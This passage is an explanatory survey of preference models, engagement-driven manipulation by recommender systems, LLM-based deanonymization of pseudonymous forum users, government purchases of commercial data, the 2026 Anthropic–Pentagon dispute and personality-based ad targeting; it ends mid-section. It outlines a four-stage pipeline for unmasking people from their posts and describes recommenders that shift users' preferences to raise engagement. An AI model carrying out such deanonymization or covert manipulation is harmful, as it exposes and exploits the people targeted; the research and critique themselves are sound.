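# AI surveillance and personalised manipulation that serve goals users do not share

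## Background: preference models, engagement and manipulation

Companies and governments use machine learning to build preference models, which predict how a particular person will respond to an item, a message or an offer. Shops and video services use these models for personalisation, which means fitting what each visitor sees to information about that visitor. Advertisers and political campaigns use them for micro-targeting, which means choosing or writing different messages for small groups or individuals based on data about them. Much of this is uncontroversial, and a catalogue of forty thousand films would be hard to use without personalisation. Problems arise when whoever runs the model pursues goals that the people it targets do not share.

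### The loop from data to influence

News feeds, adverts and chatbots rely on much the same loop. The operator collects data on a person, uses a model to predict how they will respond to various outputs, picks the output that best serves some goal, observes the response and updates the model.

A video app's records might show that a user watched two clips about knife sharpening to the end and skipped a news item. The preference model uses those records to estimate the chance that the user will finish each of several thousand other clips. It also uses the records of people with similar histories, a technique called collaborative filtering. The app plays the clip with the highest estimate, logs what the user does, and adds the log to the data for the next round of training.

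What counts as "best" depends on the system's objective, the quantity that engineers train or tune it to increase. The operator chooses the objective, and the user usually has no say. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that companies design commercial recommenders with the platform's interest in mind, and so aim for clicks, purchases and time spent. Such measures of use are usually called engagement.

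The loop also affects the user, because what people do shapes what they like, as well as the other way round. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that after many rounds it becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed by themselves, or the system has trained them into habits that raise its score. A change in wants that the system causes is called a preference shift.

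### How the objective and the user's interest come apart

Recommender systems can manipulate users without anyone intending harm. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of a recommender that engineers have tuned for engagement. Although no designer asked for it, nudging users into a very long video series might increase engagement, because people who have already watched six hours of something tend to continue whether or not they still enjoy it.

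Carroll and colleagues look for such incentives with a causal influence diagram. An analyst draws the system's choices, the user's state (mood, beliefs, habits) and the reward that training increases, then joins them with arrows for cause and effect. If a path runs from the choices to the reward through the user's state, the system can increase its reward by changing the user. The incentive depends heavily on the time span that training rewards. No recommender can get somebody addicted with a single post, but one rewarded for a month of use has thirty days in which today's post can alter the response to tomorrow's. Several platforms have considered moving to long-run measures of this sort, partly to get rid of clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note the irony that this could strengthen the incentive to manipulate users. A system with such an incentive may still never act on it if it has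 too little data or training.

A company that sincerely wants its users to be happy can still serve them badly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with an example that involves no profit motive. A party host sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would move the bowl.

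Their formal model splits the user in two. An impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A reflective self has the judgement that counts as the user's real welfare. After each item the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*, so it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Each wanted item is worth *v*. Every item, wanted or not, costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Impulse takes over after any given item with probability *p*, and so, once the reflective self has had enough, it adds a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which use up time and give nothing back. The expected welfare from a session is then

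(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose each item a user wants is worth 2, and watching any item, wanted or not, subtracts 1. A user who wants ten items and watches one more on impulse gains 9. If the items become more tempting and the user watches nine extra on impulse, the session grows to nineteen items but the gain falls to 1. With nineteen extra, the user loses 9, and a user who foresees this on reflection will stay away for good. Making items more tempting therefore raises engagement only until the user leaves. But a session can also reach nineteen items because the content got better and the user now wants eighteen of them, which gives a gain of 17. A company that counts only items watched cannot distinguish this session from the nineteen-item session with a gain of 1.

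This work is theoretical, and it assumes that the reflective self is the one to please. It does not condemn engagement in general. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to salad, which a host can safely refill. A well-meaning company needs some evidence other than consumption to tell whether its content is of that kind.

### Stated and revealed preference

A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked.

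There is a good case for trusting behaviour as evidence of what people want. People do not always report their wants honestly, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Choosing also requires people to give something up, which talking does not. Anyone can say that they like documentaries, but watching one takes up an evening. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a study of how people choose between bundles of goods, notes that only revealed preferences refer to immediate, actual choices. Economists once went much further. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a firm consensus, before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, that choices reveal consistent preferences and that these preferences measure a person's welfare.

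The technology industry reached a similar position for more practical reasons. According to Franklin and colleagues, developers of recommender systems have widely abandoned designs that rely on users' own ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well. That is a sensible reason if the goal is to predict behaviour, but it would be circular to use it as evidence that behaviour is the right guide.

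*How are Preferences Revealed?*, by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, lists five conditions that tend to separate people's choices from their actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. At least four of these conditions are present when a feed autoplays a clip from an unknown creator, between two adverts, at one in the morning before a working day.

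In an experiment reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) temporarily paid people to use social media less. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests habit. Use also fell substantially when people could set limits on their own future screen time, which suggests they had been using social media more than they wanted to. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, and in a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), they still put the share at about one-third. The drop in use under self-set limits is stronger evidence than the exact share because it doesn't depend on the model.

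What people engage with can differ from what they endorse in quality as well as quantity. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports that the twenty young adults interviewed often engaged with low-quality posts they did not endorse, though the researchers had chosen all of them because they showed such a gap.

Better data on behaviour will not settle what people want. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer who sees only what people do cannot work out both what they want and how rational they are without assuming something about what counts as a mistake. Somebody who eats a whole bowl of chips may love chips or may lack willpower, and the eating looks the same in both cases.

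Asking people helps, but people also have preferences about their preferences, which Ashton and Franklin call meta-preferences. A guilty pleasure is something a person enjoys but wishes they did not. People can also wish they liked something they dislike, as one of the two authors does with mushrooms. A recommender that gradually led that author to like mushrooms would have changed a preference to the user's benefit, so the fact that a system changed someone's tastes does not by itself show that it wronged them.

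### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree on a precise definition. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as pressure short of force, and others as trickery.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting the target's weaknesses as a decision-maker. The target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. In a longer law-review article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), they give the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, since the staff can weigh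 the offer and refuse. Threatening their jobs would be coercion, because it would leave them only one acceptable option. In all of these cases, the staff know how she is trying to influence them.

Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if it is hidden from the person being influenced. If friends parade martinis in front of a martini lover who ought not to drink, they are being unkind but not manipulative, because the temptation is in plain view. Suppose instead that the drinker, who worries about gaining weight, plans to spend the evening drinking while agreeing that it is a bad idea. Other friends hear of the plan and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them, and the drinker decides to stay sober because of them. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the drinker would admit that staying sober was the better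 decision, because it damages the drinker's authorship of the decision whether or not the outcome is worse. Ashton and Franklin do not think concealment is essential, and side with philosophers who hold that a person can see clearly how an influence works and still be manipulated by it.

Carroll and colleagues set out four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but they find problems with each and do not offer a single definition. To test the criteria, suppose a shop assistant works on commission and knows that a regular customer is lonely. On Monday the assistant mentions that the shop's £40 cookery class draws a lot of people who live alone. On Friday the assistant asks after the customer's family, chats for half an hour, and only then brings out a £400 mixer, having noticed that this customer finds it hard to refuse anyone who has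 been kind.

On Susser and colleagues' account, the two days differ fairly clearly. Monday's remark is a reason that the customer can think about. Friday's kindness is a sales technique that targets a known weakness and works only while the customer does not recognise it as a sales technique. They condemn a closely related case, in which a psychiatrist's adverts reach people suspected of depression at the hours when they are thought to feel worst.

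The four marks give a less clear answer. The incentive, the commission, was present on both days, so it cannot distinguish them. Intent distinguishes them better, because the assistant planned what happened on Friday, while a chatty colleague who happened to sell more mixers would not have. For Carroll and colleagues, software has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective, and they make no claim about consciousness. They add that there is no agreed way to measure this. Without intent as a criterion, however, a single accident during random trial and error would count as manipulation.

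Covertness is a matter of degree. The customer knows that shop assistants sell things, but not what the half-hour with this one was for. A user of an AI system may not know how it was trained, what its decision rule is, or that any system is running, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to which of these matters. The customer may love the mixer, bake for the neighbours and be less lonely by spring. Whether the assistant's influence did any harm then depends on what would have happened without it and on who judges, though Susser and colleagues would still say that the customer lost something.

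Suppose the assistant is replaced by a sales chatbot with no entry for loneliness in its data. When customers write long messages in the evening, training has made the chatbot more likely to have a long, friendly exchange with them before making an offer. The incentive, the covertness and the possible harm are the same as before, but intent is now doubtful. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent, so the question seems to become whether the firm that built or deployed the chatbot had it. Carroll and colleagues discuss one proposal to test directly whether the system would drop the pattern if it stopped working.

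Some researchers avoid these puzzles by treating all intentional influence on users as manipulation. The objection is that this definition would include a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn faster, even though the program is useful only because it influences them.

### Control or choice

In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Shoshana Zuboff (2019), a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, traces surveillance capitalism to Google in 2001. Until then, she writes, Google had used records of people's searches to improve search. Under pressure from investors, it began using the data it didn't need for the service to predict which adverts people would click. Advertisers paid for these predictions, which Google made from its users' data, and its revenue went from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

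Competition to predict better then pushed firms to gather more data, and later more varied and intimate data, from homes, cars and voices. According to Zuboff, they finally found that the surest way to forecast behaviour is to "intervene at its source and shape it". In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *High tech is watching you*, she described this as a move from monitoring people to "actuating" them, and said it takes away a person's ability to project themselves into a future of their own making.

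Defenders of personalisation argue that it helps customers, who face more goods, posts and films than they could look through, because a service that guesses well saves them the search. In a passage that Susser and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg defended Facebook's data collection on the ground that people say that "if they're going to see ads, they want them to be relevant". He was appealing to stated preferences, though Facebook's feed has relied heavily on preferences inferred from behaviour. Reviewing Zuboff's book for the free-market foundation FEE, two critics describe advertising-funded services as a trade, in which people give their attention in exchange for a service and have reason to care what they get. A review from the libertarian Cato Institute objects to Zuboff's portrayal of firms as dictating people's actions and criticises her language as hyperbolic.

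Field evidence supports the consumer-choice view. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings gave shoppers substantial welfare gains over a uniform list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. The researchers measured consumer surplus, the value of a purchase to the buyer beyond its price. Economists usually infer that value from choices, so the reliability of the result depends on how well people's choices in that setting reflect what they value. Choices are probably a good enough guide for things people think about before they buy, but less so for a feed, if a third of the use comes from poor self-control. The same estimate is also a problem for Zuboff, since it leaves about two-thirds of use with some other explanation.

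A further weakness of Zuboff's account is that some of her most striking evidence comes from practitioners describing their own work. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, for example, told her that his technology could make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people". The writer Cory Doctorow, himself a critic of the technology companies, doubts claims of this kind. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How can we fight back against surveillance capitalism?* he agrees that the giants are dangerous, but because they are monopolies. He says that people who claimed to have built a machine for lasting persuasion were "either kidding themselves or the rest of us". Practitioners' statements are evidence of what their companies are trying to do. Testing whether the technology works takes experiments with a comparison group, and most of the dispute over those experiments is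 about the size of the effect.

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD) means that the average person moved by a fifth of the typical spread between people. That would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 past about eight others. An effect in percentage points is the difference between two percentages. If 40 percent of people would have bought a mixer anyway and 44 percent bought it after a friendly chat, the chat added 4 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 10 percent.

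## Identifying people from their writing, and the data governments buy

An operator needs data on a person before its system can tailor anything to them. Pseudonyms have long kept some of this data out of reach. Someone might complain about their employer on a forum under a nickname and list the same employer on LinkedIn under their real name. Anyone who links the two accounts can attach a real name to complaints that the writer meant to keep anonymous.

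Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two classic results. Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender together are enough to identify 87 percent of the US population. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on IMDb. Both methods needed structured data that a program could compare, such as columns of dates or ratings. Forum posts lack that structure, so tracing them to their author could take a skilled investigator hours, and few accounts were worth that effort.

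In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts with high accuracy. Earlier methods had predicted traits from Facebook Likes, which are already structured data, but language models can work from unstructured text. For example, someone might post that the ferry was late again and that they still have forty mock Highers papers to mark. An attentive reader would guess that the writer teaches in a school on the Scottish coast, even though the post names neither a job nor a place.

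In 2025 Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that collects such facts from pseudonymous accounts, and reported an accuracy of 85 to 92 percent. They still searched LinkedIn by hand to put names to the profiles, a step that Lermen and colleagues automated.

### From posts to a name

The method has four stages. The *extract* stage condenses a person's posts into a short profile of their work, places, interests, writing habits and any details they reveal by accident. The *search* stage compares this profile with thousands of others and keeps the most similar ones. In the *reason* stage, a language model examines the shortlist closely and picks the most likely match, or none. The *calibrate* stage gives each match a confidence rating so that the operator can discard doubtful ones.

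Testing this requires accounts whose owners are already known. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers. In this first test, they gave an AI agent a summary of each account and let it search the web, without imposing the four stages. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for the remaining quarter or so. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

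Recall and precision measure how well such a system does. Recall is the share of findable people that it finds, here 226 out of 338, or 67 percent. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90 percent. A system that guesses only when it is nearly certain will have high precision and low recall. Low recall leaves more of an attacker's targets unidentified, while low precision means more bystanders are wrongly identified, like the 25 people to whom the agent attributed posts they had not written.

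In a second test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, comparing the four stages with an adapted version of the Netflix method. At 99 percent precision, the adapted Netflix method found one person, a recall of 0.1 percent. The four stages found about 445 people, a recall of 45.1 percent, and gave four or five wrong names. Without the *reason* stage, in which a model reads the shortlist, recall was only 4.4 percent, so most of the gain came from that stage.

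A much larger pool of candidates makes people only somewhat harder to identify. At 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000. If the trend continues, recall would be about 45 percent with a million.

### Why most people are harder to find

Lermen and colleagues think that their test profiles were easier to identify than most. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to stay anonymous, and they have probably written freely about their jobs and cities for years. Those details remain after the link is deleted. The researchers therefore warn that the tests may overstate recall. They expect precision to be less affected, because a cautious attacker can decline to guess when a profile contains little identifying information.

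In another test, the researchers found that a person's accounts were easier to link the more films they had mentioned in both. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the site's main film forum and in smaller ones, treated each person's two sets of posts as separate accounts, and tried to match them using only their opinions of films. At 90 percent precision, recall was 8.5 percent overall, rising from 3.1 percent for people who had mentioned a single film in both places to 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more.

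Another test used people who really were anonymous. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct, a recall of 27 percent and a precision of 82 percent. This test is closer to a real attack than the Hacker News test, but its results are less certain. The researchers had to check each match by hand, and they say nobody can fully verify the result.

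The two-database tests described so far also had a convenient feature: every person the system looked for was certain to be somewhere in the pool. Real searches come with no such guarantee, and precision suffers as a result. Let *m* be the share of searches in which a match exists. When there is a match, the system finds it with probability *r* (the recall) and names the wrong person with probability *w*. When there is no match, it names somebody anyway with probability *f*. Then

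precision = *mr* / (*mr* + *mw* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

Suppose that *r* is 45 percent and that *w* and *f* are each half a percent. If every search has a match, precision is 99 percent. If only one search in a hundred has a match, 10,000 searches will produce 45 right names and about 50 wrong ones, so more than half of the names are wrong even though *r*, *w* and *f* have not changed.

An attacker can respond by accepting only the matches the system is more confident about. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could find at least 9 percent of those matches, with 90 percent of the names it gave being correct. This seems too optimistic, or at least unproven. Out of a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the system would find 9 of them, so to reach 90 percent precision it could give only one false name among the other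 999,900. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts that had no match, which is far too few to establish an error rate of one in a million. They acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

### Cost more than skill

Lermen and colleagues say that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the difference is the cost. At $1 to $4 per account, trying to identify the people behind 10,000 accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000. An investigator who spent three hours on each account would need about fifteen years of full-time work.

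An investigator who needs hours to identify each person has to choose targets, such as drug dealers or blackmailers, but has less reason to choose when each identification costs a few dollars. Lermen and colleagues suggest that governments could unmask dissidents and journalists in bulk, and that companies could connect anonymous forum posts to customer records to target adverts. A lender's preference model might then use a question about debt that someone had asked on a forum under a nickname.

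There is no obvious way to prevent this. Websites can limit bulk downloading of posts, which makes identifying people harder again. AI companies can watch for misuse and train their models to refuse, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about these measures because each stage of the attack looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Writers can ask a language model to remove the clues from their posts before publishing them, a defence that Staab and colleagues have studied, but context can also identify people. Xin and colleagues found that medical records and chatbot conversations still revealed sensitive facts after commercial software had removed the personal details.

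Nyffenegger and colleagues, however, found that language models which were good at re-identifying people from Wikipedia text did poorly on anonymised court decisions. Their tests used earlier models, and a court decision contains fewer incidental personal details than a decade of forum posts. Still, the result suggests that thorough editing of a formal document can protect the people in it. Few people will edit their forum posts that thoroughly.

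### Records that agencies buy

Public posts are only one source of data about people. Phone apps and websites record where their users go and what they read, and data brokers gather these records and resell them to customers that include US government agencies.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits government searches, many of which require a warrant from a judge based on probable cause. Courts traditionally held that it did not protect records people had given to a third party, such as a bank. The Supreme Court departed from that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires the government to get a warrant before making a phone company hand over seven days of location records. In June 2026, the Court extended its reasoning to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic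 or a political rally.

Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) explains how agencies avoid this requirement. They argue that *Carpenter* applies when the government compels a company to produce records, but not when it buys them. An agency that would need a judge's approval to demand records of a person's movements from a phone company can therefore buy similar records from the person's apps without that approval.

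US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, according to a 2020 report by the news site Motherboard, cited by Just Security. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* lists insurance claims, medical bills and airline passenger records among the data federal agents can buy. In March 2026 FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau buys commercial data and uses it in its operations, according to FedScoop's *data acquisition* page.

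Leaving names out of location records is weak protection, though brokers and agencies may offer it as a defence. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by De Montjoye and colleagues in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Most people spend their nights at one address and their working days at another, so attaching a name takes few further facts.

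A government advisory group found that the intelligence agencies could not say how much commercial data they were collecting, what types it included, or what they were doing with it. EPIC, a privacy organisation, obtained the group's report through a freedom of information request and describes the finding in *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, published its first regular account of these purchases, with some figures on sensitive data and spending. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require the same of federal law enforcement, which now discloses less about its purchases than the intelligence agencies do.

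One argument for letting agencies buy these records is that anyone with the money can get them, including foreign governments, so it would be odd if only the US government had to do without. The Spokesman-Review reports that government task forces have warned for decades that US intelligence would fall behind unless it used openly available data about adversaries. This supports buying data on adversaries more than it supports buying data on Americans in bulk. It also doesn't account for the app's users, who presumably shared their location to get the right prayer times. The sale let the military use that data for another purpose without anyone asking them.

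### What a language model adds

Intelligence agencies were combining data from many sources well before language models. Just Security describes how Palantir's software links datasets through a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number, and can then show a person's routines and contacts. This matching fails when two records have no identifier in common. Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can connect records by what people wrote and how they wrote it. The models can also process reports, transcripts and posts that nobody has sorted into columns.

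Language models also make it easier to start with a trait and search for the people who have it. For example, Just Security suggests that an analyst could ask such a system who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views or is likely to join a protest against the immigration agency ICE. In the past, answering these questions would have required a large staff of readers. An interviewee in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) says that surveillance used to be limited by the collection of data and is now limited by its analysis.

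Just Security's evidence for this danger comes from press reports and official admissions about what agencies buy, and from laboratory studies of what language models can infer. The article does not document an agency using a language model on purchased data to pick out people by their opinions. It does cite the precedent of an Army intelligence programme that, during the Vietnam war, kept files on at least 100,000 Americans and infiltrated civil rights and anti-war groups.

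Mistakes could do as much damage as accurate results. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percent. The problem is even worse when an analyst searches millions of people for a few dangerous ones, because most of the names that come back may be wrong. An error could put someone on a watchlist or cost them an immigration benefit. Analysts may also fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one, and if so, they will tend to act on both.

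### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over these questions. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and Claude was running on classified military systems. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

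Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

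Anthropic objected only to some kinds of surveillance. The Spokesman-Review, citing the New York Times, says the company agreed to let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs much of the agency's electronic eavesdropping. But the company refused to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* quotes the same newspaper as giving "geolocation and web browsing data" as examples of what the Pentagon wanted to analyse.

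Just Security reports that Amodei argued the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI could combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for a great many people. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because the law permits the purchases.

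The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that no further restriction was necessary, since the law and the department's own policies already bar mass surveillance of Americans. If the two sides had meant the same thing by "surveillance", Anthropic's condition would have placed no new limits on the Pentagon. The reported request for location and browsing data suggests that they did not, and according to Just Security, the government does not count buying commercial data as surveillance.

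The Pentagon had another reason for objecting, which applies whatever it planned to do with the data. A military that relies on a supplier's software may not want that supplier deciding, possibly in the middle of an operation, which lawful uses are acceptable. There is also a democratic case for leaving such decisions to legislators and judges, who answer to the public in ways that a company does not. That argument is weaker here because Congress had not settled the question. The House of Representatives had voted to ban many of these purchases, but the Senate had not taken up the bill.

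Other companies accepted the Pentagon's approach, and in May 2026 it announced deals with eight of them, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance. According to Just Security, such assurances rest on the unstated assumption that bought data does not count as surveillance. Unless a contract says that analysing purchased records counts, the Pentagon could run OpenAI's models on those records and consider itself within the terms. In early March, days after Anthropic's refusal, Laperruque (2026) had already questioned the agreement in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense*.

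One company's refusal was unlikely to keep the capability from the government. Lermen and colleagues ran their four-stage system on commercially available models from several of Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's refusal denied the Pentagon a particular model and drew attention to the gap in the law, but its competitors were free to supply theirs.

### Courts and Congress

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one of them. The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

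But the government won the second case. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, though Anthropic has said it is considering further review. Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier, so neither settled whether agencies may buy Americans' records or analyse them with AI.

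Congress could settle this by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying certain kinds of sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed the bill in 2024 with support from both parties, but it got no further. Similar proposals, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, were still pending in July 2026. In the meantime, the agencies work under a 2024 policy framework that promises extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data but, as Just Security complains, does not say that location records are sensitive, leaving each agency to decide.

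By December 2026 the issue had become part of a larger argument over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require US companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans. The FBI can then search the collected messages for Americans' communications without a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives FBI figures showing that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 number was about a third higher than the 5,518 searches in 2024, though the government describes it as "slightly increased".

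Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but a court had approved a year of collection in March, so the programme can run until 17 March 2027. Intelligence officials want Congress to renew it, and warn that delay would endanger lives. Some members hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but the outcome was still unsettled on 18 November. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose the plan. They want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, and a separate ban on buying data to get around the need for a warrant. The warrant requirement would cover only messages collected under Section 702, so the ban is needed to restrict what agencies get from brokers.

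The timing may help the reformers. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before January 2027, when their party takes control of both houses. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing opponent of warrantless searches, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. If the defence bill passes without a renewal, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the court's approval runs out.

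## Cambridge Analytica and GoLaxy: two firms that sold psychological targeting

Government agencies buy personal records mainly to learn about people. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that closed in 2018, and GoLaxy, a data company in Beijing, promised to use such records to change what people think. Much of their frightening reputation comes from their own sales claims. To do what they promised, they would have had to guess something true about each person, find a message that works better on people of that kind, and show it to them. Researchers have published tests of parts of this process, mostly using adverts for beauty products and phone games.

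### Predicting traits from Likes

Cambridge Analytica's pitch drew on academic research into personality. In 2007 David Stillwell, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, built myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people a personality test. Volunteers shared their scores with the researchers, along with their Likes, which are public marks of approval for pages, products and posts. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers to study how much a person's Likes reveal about them.

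They began with a huge table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked that item and 0 if not. Nearly every cell was 0, since the average volunteer had only 170 Likes. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then condensed the columns into 100 components, each of them a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together. This gave every person 100 scores, *C*₁ to *C*₁₀₀, from which the model predicted a trait such as age with a weighted sum:

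age = α + β₁*C*₁ + β₂*C*₂ + … + β₁₀₀*C*₁₀₀.

The researchers fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the volunteers and checked the predictions on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had checked the predictions on every tenth. For traits with two categories, they used a similar sum to estimate a probability.

The model could tell Black from white Americans with 95 percent accuracy, gay from straight men with 88 percent, and Democrats from Republicans with 85 percent. Its accuracy was only 60 percent in telling whether someone's parents had separated before that person turned 21. The 88 percent means that in 88 out of 100 randomly chosen pairs of one gay and one straight man, the model would give the gay man the higher score. Only 4.3 percent of the men in the sample counted as gay, so a list of the men with high scores could still contain many straight men.

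Personality was harder to predict. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and less for the other traits. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 puts about 63 percent of people on the correct side of the average, compared with 50 percent by chance. The personality test is itself imprecise. When people take the openness test twice, their scores correlate at only 0.50, so their Likes are nearly as informative as a second test. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a later meta-analysis, which pooled many studies and found similar correlations of between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits.

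Guesses of this quality are often wrong about individuals, but an advertiser who reaches a million people can still profit from them. Users also find it hard to avoid giving themselves away, because the likes that reveal a trait often have no obvious connection to it. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, and fewer than 5 percent of the users counted as gay had liked any explicitly gay group. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies and governments could make such predictions about large numbers of people without their consenting or noticing.

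### Adverts matched to personality

Knowing that someone is outgoing helps an advertiser only if outgoing people respond to a different advert. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested this with three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes typical of introverts, such as the science-fiction series Stargate, and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh".

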